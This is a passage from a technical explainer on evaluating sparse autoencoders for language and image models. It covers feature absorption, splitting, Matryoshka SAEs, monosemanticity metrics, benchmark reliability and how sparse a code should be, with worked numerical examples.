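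Absorption creates a mismatch between a latent's encoder and its atom. The general latent's atom stays correct, but its encoder gets a negative weight on the specific concept. The specific latent has a correct encoder and an atom that mixes the two concepts. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this mismatch to detect absorption, but warn that an encoder and its atom can differ for other reasons.

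### The first-letter task

Looking for absorption in a language model requires a general concept that is easy to label. Chanin and colleagues used a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at the new word. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier, on the labeled activations to find the direction that represents each letter.

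They then examined Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. One SAE for layer 3 has a latent that fires on most words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead.

The "short" atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. This effect was no longer significant after the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" atom, so the model was using the "starts with S" part of that atom.

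They measured the absorption rate for each letter as follows:

1. Find the latent, or the few latents, that best predict the letter.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each such word, estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the score (logit) of the correct letter relative to the average of the others.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.
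5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other models. The rate was higher for wider SAEs and for those with lower L0, though it varied a lot between letters.

This measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the general direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer.

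*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, extended the measure to cover partial absorption, absorption by several latents, and all layers. Rates on this broader measure can be very high. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

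Absorption also occurs outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent no longer fired on those names.

In *HiPACE* (2026), absorption means something different: a general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose a text mentions k fruits. An SAE can use k latents, or a single latent for "fruit" that leaves out what distinguishes them. If each omission adds α² to the squared error and each active latent costs λ, the single latent is cheaper when

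**λ > α²k/(k − 1)**

For three fruits and α = 0.5, this happens when λ exceeds 0.375. The code then no longer shows which fruits were present, whereas in the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, it still contains all the information.

### Splitting: a fault or a finer description

Splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a smaller SAE and three in a larger one. Of the three, one fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

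Sparsity favors splitting for the same reason it favors absorption. Suppose 10% of inputs mention a day of the week, and each names exactly one of the seven days. If a general latent and one of seven specific latents fire on each of these inputs, their average L0 is 0.2. If every specific atom also contains the general direction, the general latent never has to fire, and the average falls to 0.1.

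Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few latents. If one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split. In one SAE, a second latent raised the score for the letter L by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. One of the two latents fired on capital L and the other on lowercase l.

They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself. Both latents are easy to find, and an analyst can combine them to get "starts with L". Absorption is harder to repair, because the missing cases are spread across latents for individual words, and nothing about a latent for "short" suggests that it is also needed to detect the letter S.

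Bussmann and colleagues see more of a problem with splitting. If a wide SAE has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, its dictionary lacks a concept that the language model may use. Someone tracing the model's computation would then find several connections where the model has only one.

So the same split can be harmless for one purpose and harmful for another. To detect a concept, an analyst needs a few identifiable latents that together cover all its cases. To explain a computation, the analyst also has to know whether later layers use the general direction or respond to the specific concepts separately. The latents' firing patterns can't show which, but experiments that change the general and specific directions independently could.

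*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes and found that some latents in the larger ones carried information that the smaller ones had missed. Bussmann and colleagues reported that when the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the latents were new in this sense, and the rest represented similar concepts more sparsely.

Some latents in larger SAEs combined several latents from a smaller one. To separate these combinations, the researchers trained a "meta-SAE" on the atoms of another SAE. Chanin and colleagues cite an "Einstein" latent that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The general concepts can thus still be recovered from the atoms, much as repeated SNMF merged the atoms for single days into "day of week".

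### Can training get stuck in absorption?

The counting argument explains absorption as a better solution to the training problem. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) explains it differently, as a worse solution where training can get stuck. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025 as *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also covers transcoders and crosscoders, which reconstruct activations from several sources at once.

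They assume that activations are exact sums of concept directions with nonnegative strengths, and that each of n concepts is absent with probability at least S. The SAE has no biases, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. If concepts are rare enough, almost every nonzero activation contains only one, so the loss is approximately a sum over single concepts:

**Σ M_c ‖v_c − Dσ(Wv_c)‖²**

Here v_c is the direction of concept c, M_c depends on its frequency and strength, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU or TopK. As long as the set of latents that fire for each concept doesn't change, this loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. The researchers call it piecewise biconvex.

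As a result, a dictionary with more latents than concepts can have zero loss and contain none of the true directions. How serious this problem is depends on the sparsity limit. It disappears with TopK and k = 1, because zero loss on single-concept inputs then requires every concept's direction to match an atom.

Another consequence is that training can stop at a polysemantic latent. In their example, there are two concepts with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents and k = 1. The first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½), and the second never fires:

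| Concept | First coefficient | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (½, ½) | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (½, ½) | ½ |

The encoder and decoder gradients are both zero, even though two pure latents would have no error. The main obstacle is the dead latent, because the total error would still be 1 if the first latent represented only one concept and the second stayed dead. This helps explain why it works to reset dead latents to new directions during training, as Bricken and colleagues did.

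According to the paper's theorem on absorption, nested concepts create similar traps. One latent captures some of the specific concepts, another responds to the rest, and neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other is fixed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the approximate loss leaves out every input with two concepts, including every text where "Monday" and "day of the week" occur together. It therefore omits the saving in L0 from the opening example. The cause matters in practice because a better starting point could keep an SAE from getting stuck, but it wouldn't help if absorption has the lowest loss.

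The approximation also requires extreme sparsity. Its error is at most C(n(1 − S))², where C is the largest possible squared error and n(1 − S) is an upper limit on the average number of concepts per input. This bound is 1% of C when n(1 − S) is 0.1, but it reaches C and becomes uninformative when n(1 − S) is 1. SAEs for language models typically have dozens of active latents per input.

The proposed fix is feature anchoring, which ties some learned directions to ones the analyst already knows. Tang and colleagues report that it substantially improved the recovery of concepts on synthetic data and also helped on activations from real networks. Anchoring loses part of an SAE's appeal, though, because someone has to supply the anchors. It suits an analyst who already has a reliable direction for "day of the week" better than one who wants to discover which concepts a layer represents.

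### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE makes absorption costly, because each of its nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation:

**Σ ‖a − âₘ‖² + α L_aux**

The sum is over the chosen sizes m, âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and L_aux is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Their SAE computes one code with BatchTopK and uses successively longer prefixes of it for the reconstructions.

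In the opening example, let the inner dictionary contain only the "day of the week" latent:

| | Inner error | Full error | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Absorption | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the general latent doesn't fire on Monday texts, the inner dictionary misses both concepts instead of one. Absorption then lowers L0 by 0.1 but raises the error by 0.1. With a penalty of λ per active latent, absorption reduces the total loss only if λ is above 1. With a penalty that high, using a latent for a concept of strength 1 in an ordinary SAE would increase the loss.

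The measured drop in absorption was large. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The loss in reconstruction mattered less for the language model, whose predictions from the reconstructed activations were about as good as with other SAEs at higher L0. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still fired on both.

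Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of seven designs. Both studies report that Matryoshka SAEs did better on two benchmarks that test whether switching off a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others. This benchmark evidence is weak, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that with 500 latents switched off, scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, so its noise is less well known, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be noise alone.

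The inner dictionaries also add hedging. In the same example, suppose the general atom contains 0.2 times as much "Monday" as "day of the week". The inner error falls from 0.1 to 0.072, while the full error rises only from 0 to 0.008. With equal weights and no decoder bias, the mixed atom therefore has a lower total error than the pure one. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues compare the two faults:

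| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | Sparsity | Lower reconstruction error |
| Which concepts it affects | Nested | Any that are correlated |
| Which of the two concepts have latents | Both | Only one |
| When it gets worse | In wider SAEs | In narrower SAEs |
| Where the mixing appears | Differently in encoder and atom | Alike in encoder and atom |

Making an ordinary SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore risks more hedging. Giving the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE less weight can bring absorption back. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each level by the number of latents it added, the language model's predictions improved but absorption got worse.

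The number of levels involves a similar trade-off. Three levels gave more absorption than five. Ten levels gave slightly less than five, but the latents were harder to interpret and the reconstructions preserved less of the language model's performance.

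## Testing whether a latent stands for one concept

L0 and reconstruction error are easy to measure, but neither shows whether a latent is monosemantic. On synthetic data, an analyst can compare the latents with the concepts that generated the activations. Nobody has a list of those concepts for a real model, so every test on real activations uses a substitute, such as how similar a latent's inputs are or how well a language model can describe them.

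### Synthetic data with known concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the SynthSAEBench benchmark from 16,384 synthetic concepts in 768 dimensions. It records the direction of every concept and which inputs contain it, so an analyst can test the atoms and the coefficients separately.

To test the atoms, pair each one with a different concept so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then average over the pairs. For m atoms and c concepts, this gives the mean correlation coefficient:

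**MCC = (1/min(m, c)) Σ |cos(dᵢ, vₗ)|**

MCC matches each atom to a different concept, so it penalises duplicate atoms, unlike the measure P from the tradeoff theorem. For example, if two concepts are at right angles and both atoms point along the first, P is 0 and MCC is ½.

We can test the coefficients by treating each latent as a detector for the concept its atom most resembles. Precision is the share of inputs activating the latent that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the latent. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

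Absorption shows why both tests are necessary. In the earlier example, "day of the week" occurs in 30% of inputs, and a third of those also contain "Monday". The general latent's atom has a cosine similarity of 1 with "day of the week", but the latent doesn't fire on Monday texts, so its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 0.8. The Monday latent detects "Monday" with an F1 score of 1, but its atom mixes both concepts and has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with "Monday".

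None of the five SAE designs tested on SynthSAEBench had an average F1 score above about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained enough information to detect them. The SAEs had no labels and only a quarter as many latents as concepts, so some hedging was to be expected.

The benchmark also shows that reconstruction can be a misleading measure of latent quality. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When the researchers made the concepts overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, but their latents got worse.

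Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Every concept in it is a single direction, and the researchers had to guess how many concepts a real model has and how strongly they are correlated. An SAE design that fails under these favourable conditions probably won't work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

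On a real model, people usually begin with the inputs that activate a latent most. Suppose a latent in an image model fires on six images:

| Image shows | Number of images | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | 2 | 1 |
| A car | 4 | 0.25 |

This latent seems to stand for cats if we look only at its two strongest activations, but most of the images that activate it show cars. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues found has a milder version of this problem, because most of the text that weakly activates it isn't Arabic.

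Automated explanation can go wrong in the same way. In the SAEBench version, which Chanin describes, one language model describes a latent, and a second uses the description to predict which new examples activate it. The score is how often the second model's predictions are right.

Suppose a latent activates most strongly on two images of cats and more weakly on four images of cars, and its description is "cats". A second model uses the description to predict which images activate the latent. If the test uses only the two cat images and two images that don't activate the latent, every prediction is right. If it uses all six active images and six inactive ones, the model misses the four cars and gets 8 out of 12. The score therefore depends on the range of activations in the test.

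A description can also be accurate while naming more than one concept. "Cats or cars" would predict all six activations, so the latent would get a perfect score despite being polysemantic. A more basic concern is that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on automated explanation and sparse probing, a finding Chanin cites from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE to measure the test's noise. If two SAEs each get a single run of automated explanation, their scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Repeating the test doesn't show whether the score measures the right thing. Chanin couldn't check that on synthetic data either, because the data contain no text for a language model to describe.

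### The Monosemanticity Score and class purity

The Monosemanticity Score, from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, uses all of a latent's activations and needs no description. It works as follows:

1. Run many images through a separate image encoder, and compute the cosine similarity s between every two images.
2. Rescale the latent's coefficients so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
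3. Average the similarities over all pairs of different images, weighting each pair by the product of its two rescaled coefficients.

**MS = Σ zₙzₘsₙₘ / Σ zₙzₘ**

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. The researchers can't have used this formula, because a latent that fires on few images would score almost zero, while their best latents score close to 1.

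For the latent above, let two cats or two cars have a similarity of 0.8, and a cat and a car 0.1:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Weight of each | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two cars | 6 | 0.0625 | 0.8 |
| A cat and a car | 8 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The weighted similarities add up to 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3 and the weights add up to 3.375, so the score is 0.39. Using only the two strongest images would give a score of 0.8, the same as for a latent that fires only on cats.

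People's judgments mostly match the score. Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants pairs of image sets, each containing images that strongly activate one unit, and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Participants saw only strongly activating images, so the study doesn't validate the score for weak activations.

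In the image model CLIP, no neuron in the layers tested scored above 0.01, whereas the best latent of a BatchTopK SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. That SAE had as many latents as the layer had neurons, so extra width can't explain the gap. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00 in every layer.

But the rescaling step puts neurons at a disadvantage. A latent is zero on most images, so those images get no weight in its score. The neurons in this comparison can have negative activations, and their typical activation probably ends up near the middle of the range after rescaling. Almost every pair of images then counts, and the neuron's score comes close to the average similarity of random images, even if the images that activate it most strongly all show the same thing. The table also lists only the best scores, so it doesn't show how well a typical latent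 does. In a very wide SAE, some latents may score 1 only because they fire on a few nearly identical images.

The score also depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that two images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, a model trained on images alone. If an encoder gave the cat and the car a similarity of 0.6, and two images of the same kind 0.9, the latent in the example would score 0.72 instead of 0.39. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports 0.87 for text and 0.49 for images in the same layer, and concludes that monosemantic latents are harder to learn for images. If similarity behaves differently for text and for images, that could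 produce part of the gap.

If the images have labels, class purity can be measured without the encoder. It is the share of a latent's active images that belong to their most common class. Four of the six images that activate the example latent show cars, so its purity is 67%. The two that activate it most strongly both show cats, so its purity on those two alone is 100%.

Purity is reliable only when the labels match the concepts that latents stand for. A latent for fur fires on cats, dogs and rabbits, so it gets a low purity although it stands for one concept, while a latent that fires on two unrelated parts of a car gets a high purity because both parts fall under the label "car".

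### Overlap between active latents

Filus and Pokuciński proposed a measure in July 2026 that needs neither labels nor an encoder. They call it the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after a psychologist's theory that people judge similarity by counting shared and distinct features. Here the features are the SAE's own latents:

1. For each image, list the latents whose coefficients are above their average in the training data.
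2. Take the images that have the latent in question on their list, and sample up to 1,000 pairs of them.
3. For each pair, divide the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one.
4. Average the results.

Suppose each of the six images has four latents on its list, including the one being tested. Two images of the same kind share three latents, and a cat and a car share only the tested one. The overlap is then 3/5 = 0.6 for the seven pairs of the same kind and 1/7 ≈ 0.14 for the eight mixed pairs, which averages to a score of 0.36. A pure latent would score 0.6. Every image counts equally, so the cars lower the score however strongly the cats activate the latent.

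The measure works only if inputs that share a concept also resemble each other in other ways. A latent for the colour red would score low because red objects have little else in common. A latent mixing two concepts that usually occur together would score high, so the measure is weak at detecting hedging.

To compare it with the Monosemanticity Score, Filus and Pokuciński computed the rank correlation between the two across the latents of each SAE. They trained 18 SAEs for each of three image models:

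| Image model | Average similarity of two images | Correlation, TopK SAEs | Correlation, BatchTopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.77 to 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.86 | 0.22 to 0.90 |

The two scores agree best on DINOv3, where unrelated images are least similar. This fits the researchers' view that CLIP's geometry distorts the Monosemanticity Score. However, they used each image model as its own encoder, so both scores depend on the same model's representations of the images. Their agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm that either score measures monosemanticity.

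They also tested whether the scores predict how well a concept can be deleted. They trained a classifier on each SAE's codes, switched off the latents that mattered most for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. When they switched off a single latent, SAEs with higher average scores lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 for the two measures. But the SAEs also differed in how many latents were active. A code with 10 active latents has to concentrate information more than one with 64, which could raise both the scores and the effect of deletion.

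### Sparse probing

In sparse probing, the analyst selects the k latents that best distinguish inputs with a labelled concept from inputs without it, fits a logistic regression on their coefficients, and measures its accuracy on new inputs. With k = 1, this tests whether the concept has a latent of its own.

High accuracy on this test shows that a latent detects the concept, but the latent may also respond to other concepts. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Korean text and to three unrelated kinds of text. If the dataset contrasts Korean text with English news, this neuron could detect Korean accurately because none of its other triggers appear in the test.

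Sparse probing was the most reliable of the SAEBench tests that Chanin audited. On SAEs trained on synthetic data, its rank correlation with MCC was 0.70 when the probe used one latent and 0.76 when it used four. With 16 latents, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test barely distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones.

More datasets make the test more precise. SAEBench's original version uses 5 datasets, and with one latent, two SAEs' scores must differ by 0.035 for a single run to compare them reliably. A newer version uses 113 datasets and reduces the required difference to 0.004. Even so, small design choices are hard to compare. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, a different variant scored highest for each seed in the original version with one latent.

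Checking against known concepts can also show that a test is flawed. One SAEBench test trains a classifier with a built-in bias, such as associating doctors with men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the analyst switches off the relevant latents. Chanin ran the synthetic version of this test on a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and coefficients, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

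Searching thousands of latents for the best match also produces false hits. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried to limit these by generating a decoy for each latent, with the same correlations as the original but no link of its own to the label. The method keeps a latent only if it is clearly more useful than its decoy for predicting the label. Among 512 very active latents from Pythia-70M, it kept 129 as related to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false hits. The method generates decoys as if coefficients followed a bell curve, but most coefficients are zero, so the rate of false hits may exceed 10%. Like sparse probing, the method tests for a link to one label, so a latent that passes may still be polysemantic.

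### Words with several meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, test whether latents separate the meanings of one word. They use 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word means the same thing, and in the other half it doesn't, as with "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". For each sentence, they find the latent that is most active at the word:

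| | Same latent strongest | Different latents strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | True positive | False negative |
| Different meanings | False positive | True negative |

This test is demanding because the token is identical in both sentences, so a latent that only detects the token "space" will fail. It also has the advantage of not needing a language model as a judge.

SAEs with a plain ReLU had the highest F1 scores, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK SAEs. The researchers conclude that better reconstruction at a given L0 doesn't necessarily make latents more monosemantic.

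The F1 score is a questionable basis for this ranking because it can favor an SAE that can't distinguish any meanings. If the same latent were strongest in every sentence, precision would be 50% and recall 100%, for an F1 score of 0.67. An SAE that uses the same latent for 60% of the pairs with the same meaning, and different latents for 70% of the pairs with different meanings, has a precision of 67%, a recall of 60% and an F1 score of 0.63. The second SAE scores lower, although it classifies 65% of the pairs correctly and the first only 50%. An analyst should also report specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings that get different latents, which would be 0% for the first SAE and 70% for the second.

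Specificity rose in deeper layers, where the language model has had more layers to infer the meaning from context. A low value in an early layer may therefore occur because the model has not yet distinguished the meanings, not because the SAE failed to separate them. The test also misses cases where a weaker latent distinguishes the meanings, because it uses only the strongest one.

### An audit based on the tradeoff theorem

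*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* proposes a way to rank these many imperfect scores without knowing the true concepts. The audit is based on the paper's theorem that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable L0 or error. It uses every pair of trained SAEs in which one has a lower L0 or a lower error and is no worse on the other. That SAE is expected to be more polysemantic, so a score that orders the pair the other way counts as a violation. A random score would violate the expected order in half of the pairs on average.

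These are some of the violation rates for SAEs trained on Gemma activations:

| Score | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

The paper concludes that no common score clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated explanation, the most expensive one, is the furthest off.

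The audit's weakness is that it compares trained SAEs, while the theorem is about the best possible SAE within given limits. One trained SAE can be worse than another in every respect. In the earlier example with legal text and Monday, two pure atoms reconstruct every input with an average L0 of 1. The mixed atoms (1, −½) and (−½, 1) also reconstruct every input, but with an average L0 of 1.4. The pure SAE has the lower L0, so under the audit's rule it should be more polysemantic, but its P is 0 and the mixed SAE's is 0.2. The audit would therefore count a violation against P itself, the exact measure that the scores are supposed to approximate.

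A version of the test that follows the theorem would compare the lowest polysemanticity among all SAEs within a strict sparsity limit with the lowest among all SAEs within a looser one. But the theorem holds for any score, not just polysemanticity, so even randomly assigned scores would pass, and the test can't distinguish good scores from bad ones.

The 89% may only mean that automated explanation gives better SAEs higher scores. An SAE with more latents or better training can have a lower error at the same L0 and also be easier to describe, and the audit would count that as a violation. The paper calls its criterion necessary but not sufficient, but for trained SAEs it isn't necessary either. Chanin's comparison with known concepts is better evidence for sparse probing. The case against automated explanation rests on the random baselines and the choice of activations.

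### DUNE: splitting neurons without a sparse code

Bağcı and colleagues compared principal component analysis (PCA), SNMF and several SAEs on the same image model, DINOv2, along with their own method, DUNE. DUNE doesn't learn a sparse code. It splits each neuron into several subunits:

1. Collect the image regions that activate the neuron most.
2. For each region, compute how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed.
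3. Group the regions by these contributions, on the assumption that different concepts reach the neuron through different inputs.
4. Create one subunit per group, and divide the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits so that they add up to the original weights.

The subunits always sum to the original activation before the nonlinear function, so the network behaves exactly as before.

The comparison uses three measures of monosemanticity. For the first, three vision-language models judge how coherent each unit's strongest images are, which gives a ranking of the methods. Coherence measures the similarity of the strongest images in the model's own representation. Simulation describes each unit with one concept and measures how well that description predicts its activation on all images. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the activations with their reconstructions and tested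 the network's accuracy:

| Method | Judges' rank | Coherence | Simulation | Variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 9 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| PCA | 5 | 33.0 | 14.5 | 84% | 81.8% |
| SNMF | 1 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 57% | 78.3% |
| TopK SAE | 8 | 47.6 | 26.7 | 89% | 82.2% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 6 | 50.6 | 30.0 | 89% | 82.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 7 | 52.1 | 30.2 | 89% | 82.1% |
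| Archetypal SAE | 4 | 51.6 | 33.0 | 85% | 81.3% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 3 | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 2 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

PCA kept most of the variance, but the images that most strongly activated its directions were slightly less coherent than those for the original neurons. It used a quarter as many directions as there were neurons, and the other methods used eight times as many units.

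The judges ranked SNMF first, and its coherence was about the same as a BatchTopK SAE's, but it did worse on simulation. The images that activate its latents most strongly look good, but a single description predicts the full range of activations less well. This is consistent with the idea that strong activations alone make a latent seem more like a single concept than it is.

Gillis and Kumar's theorem implies that SNMF can reconstruct any activation perfectly when it has eight times as many atoms as neurons. Its low faithfulness of 57% must therefore come from how the researchers fitted the matrices or computed the coefficients, so other settings could give a different balance.

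Among the SAEs, matching pursuit scored best with the judges and on coherence. On simulation, it came second to the archetypal SAE, which is meant to find more consistent latents from run to run. But matching pursuit SAEs had poor latents on SynthSAEBench. The synthetic concepts may differ from an image model's concepts in a way that affects matching pursuit. Or the scores on real images may measure something other than whether a latent stands for one concept, so neither result alone is enough to choose a design.

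DUNE had the best coherence and simulation scores. It also lost no accuracy, because its construction guarantees perfect faithfulness. The coherence score favors DUNE, which forms its subunits by grouping strong activations. The simulation score, which also covers weak activations, is stronger evidence. DUNE helps an analyst understand a particular neuron, but its coefficients are dense and often negative, and subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept, so it doesn't give a short list of the concepts in an input.

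### Whether another run finds the same latents

If a latent represents something in the network, another SAE trained on the same activations should find it too, but often it doesn't. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their latents.

In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how this depends on the amount of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They paired up the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by atoms, with the highest total cosine similarity. A latent has a counterpart if both pairings choose the same partner. It counts as strictly matched if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma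 2 2B:

| SAE | Tokens | Has a counterpart | Strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

With 25 to 50 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to the full SAE's, and sparse probing results barely changed with the amount of data. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual tests even though most of its latents would look different after more training.

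A latent and its counterpart in another SAE can represent different concepts. In one example, a latent in the smaller SAE represented medical topics such as cancer, but its counterpart in the full SAE fired on mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, both latents represented comparative words followed by "than" or "as".

The counterpart figures may also be inflated. In two of the three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. The latents may then match because they started out the same, rather than because each run learned the same concept independently.

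It's also unclear how much of the trend is due to the amount of data. The paper states that all runs had the same number of training steps and that each activation was used only once. These statements conflict, because at a batch size of 2,048, 5 million tokens would last about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000. If the small runs were that short, their low match rates partly reflect unfinished training. The comparison also lacks a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens with a different seed, which would show how high the match rate can get.

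Latents that differ between runs aren't necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, who found that seed-dependent latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that recur. Different runs may therefore use different axes for the same part of activation space, in which case an analyst could trust the subspace but not the individual latent.

Recurrence doesn't prove that a latent is monosemantic either. PCA finds the same directions every time, yet it scored poorly on coherence and simulation. If a joint atom for legal text and Monday gives the lowest error under a strict sparsity limit, we should expect repeated runs to find it.

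## Choosing how sparse the code should be

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. This plot can't show which L0 is best, because allowing more active latents almost always lowers the error. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents on GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. These are the normalized errors for layer 6:

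| Active latents allowed | Error |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.065 |
| 64 | 0.051 |
| 128 | 0.039 |
| 256 | 0.026 |
| 512 | 0.0089 |
| 1,024 | 0.00017 |
| 2,048 | 0.00019 |

The only sharp drop, by a factor of about fifty, comes between 512 and 1,024 active latents. This is probably because the vectors have 768 coordinates, and an SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct almost any vector. The drop is therefore little evidence of how many concepts an input contains.

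Lower reconstruction error can also mean worse latents, because an SAE whose L0 is too low can reconstruct activations better than the correct dictionary by mixing concepts.

### Overlap between atoms

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at the atoms instead. If many atoms pick up some of the same concept, they no longer point in separate directions. The average overlap over all pairs of m atoms is

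**c = 2/(m(m − 1)) Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|**

The analyst trains SAEs of the same width at several values of L0, computes c for each, and plots c against L0. As L0 decreases, c stays fairly flat and then jumps. The estimate is the value of L0 at the bend just before the jump.

Take three concepts at right angles, and suppose the Monday atom has picked up some legal text and the Korean atom some "minus legal text":

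| Atom | Legal text | Monday | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
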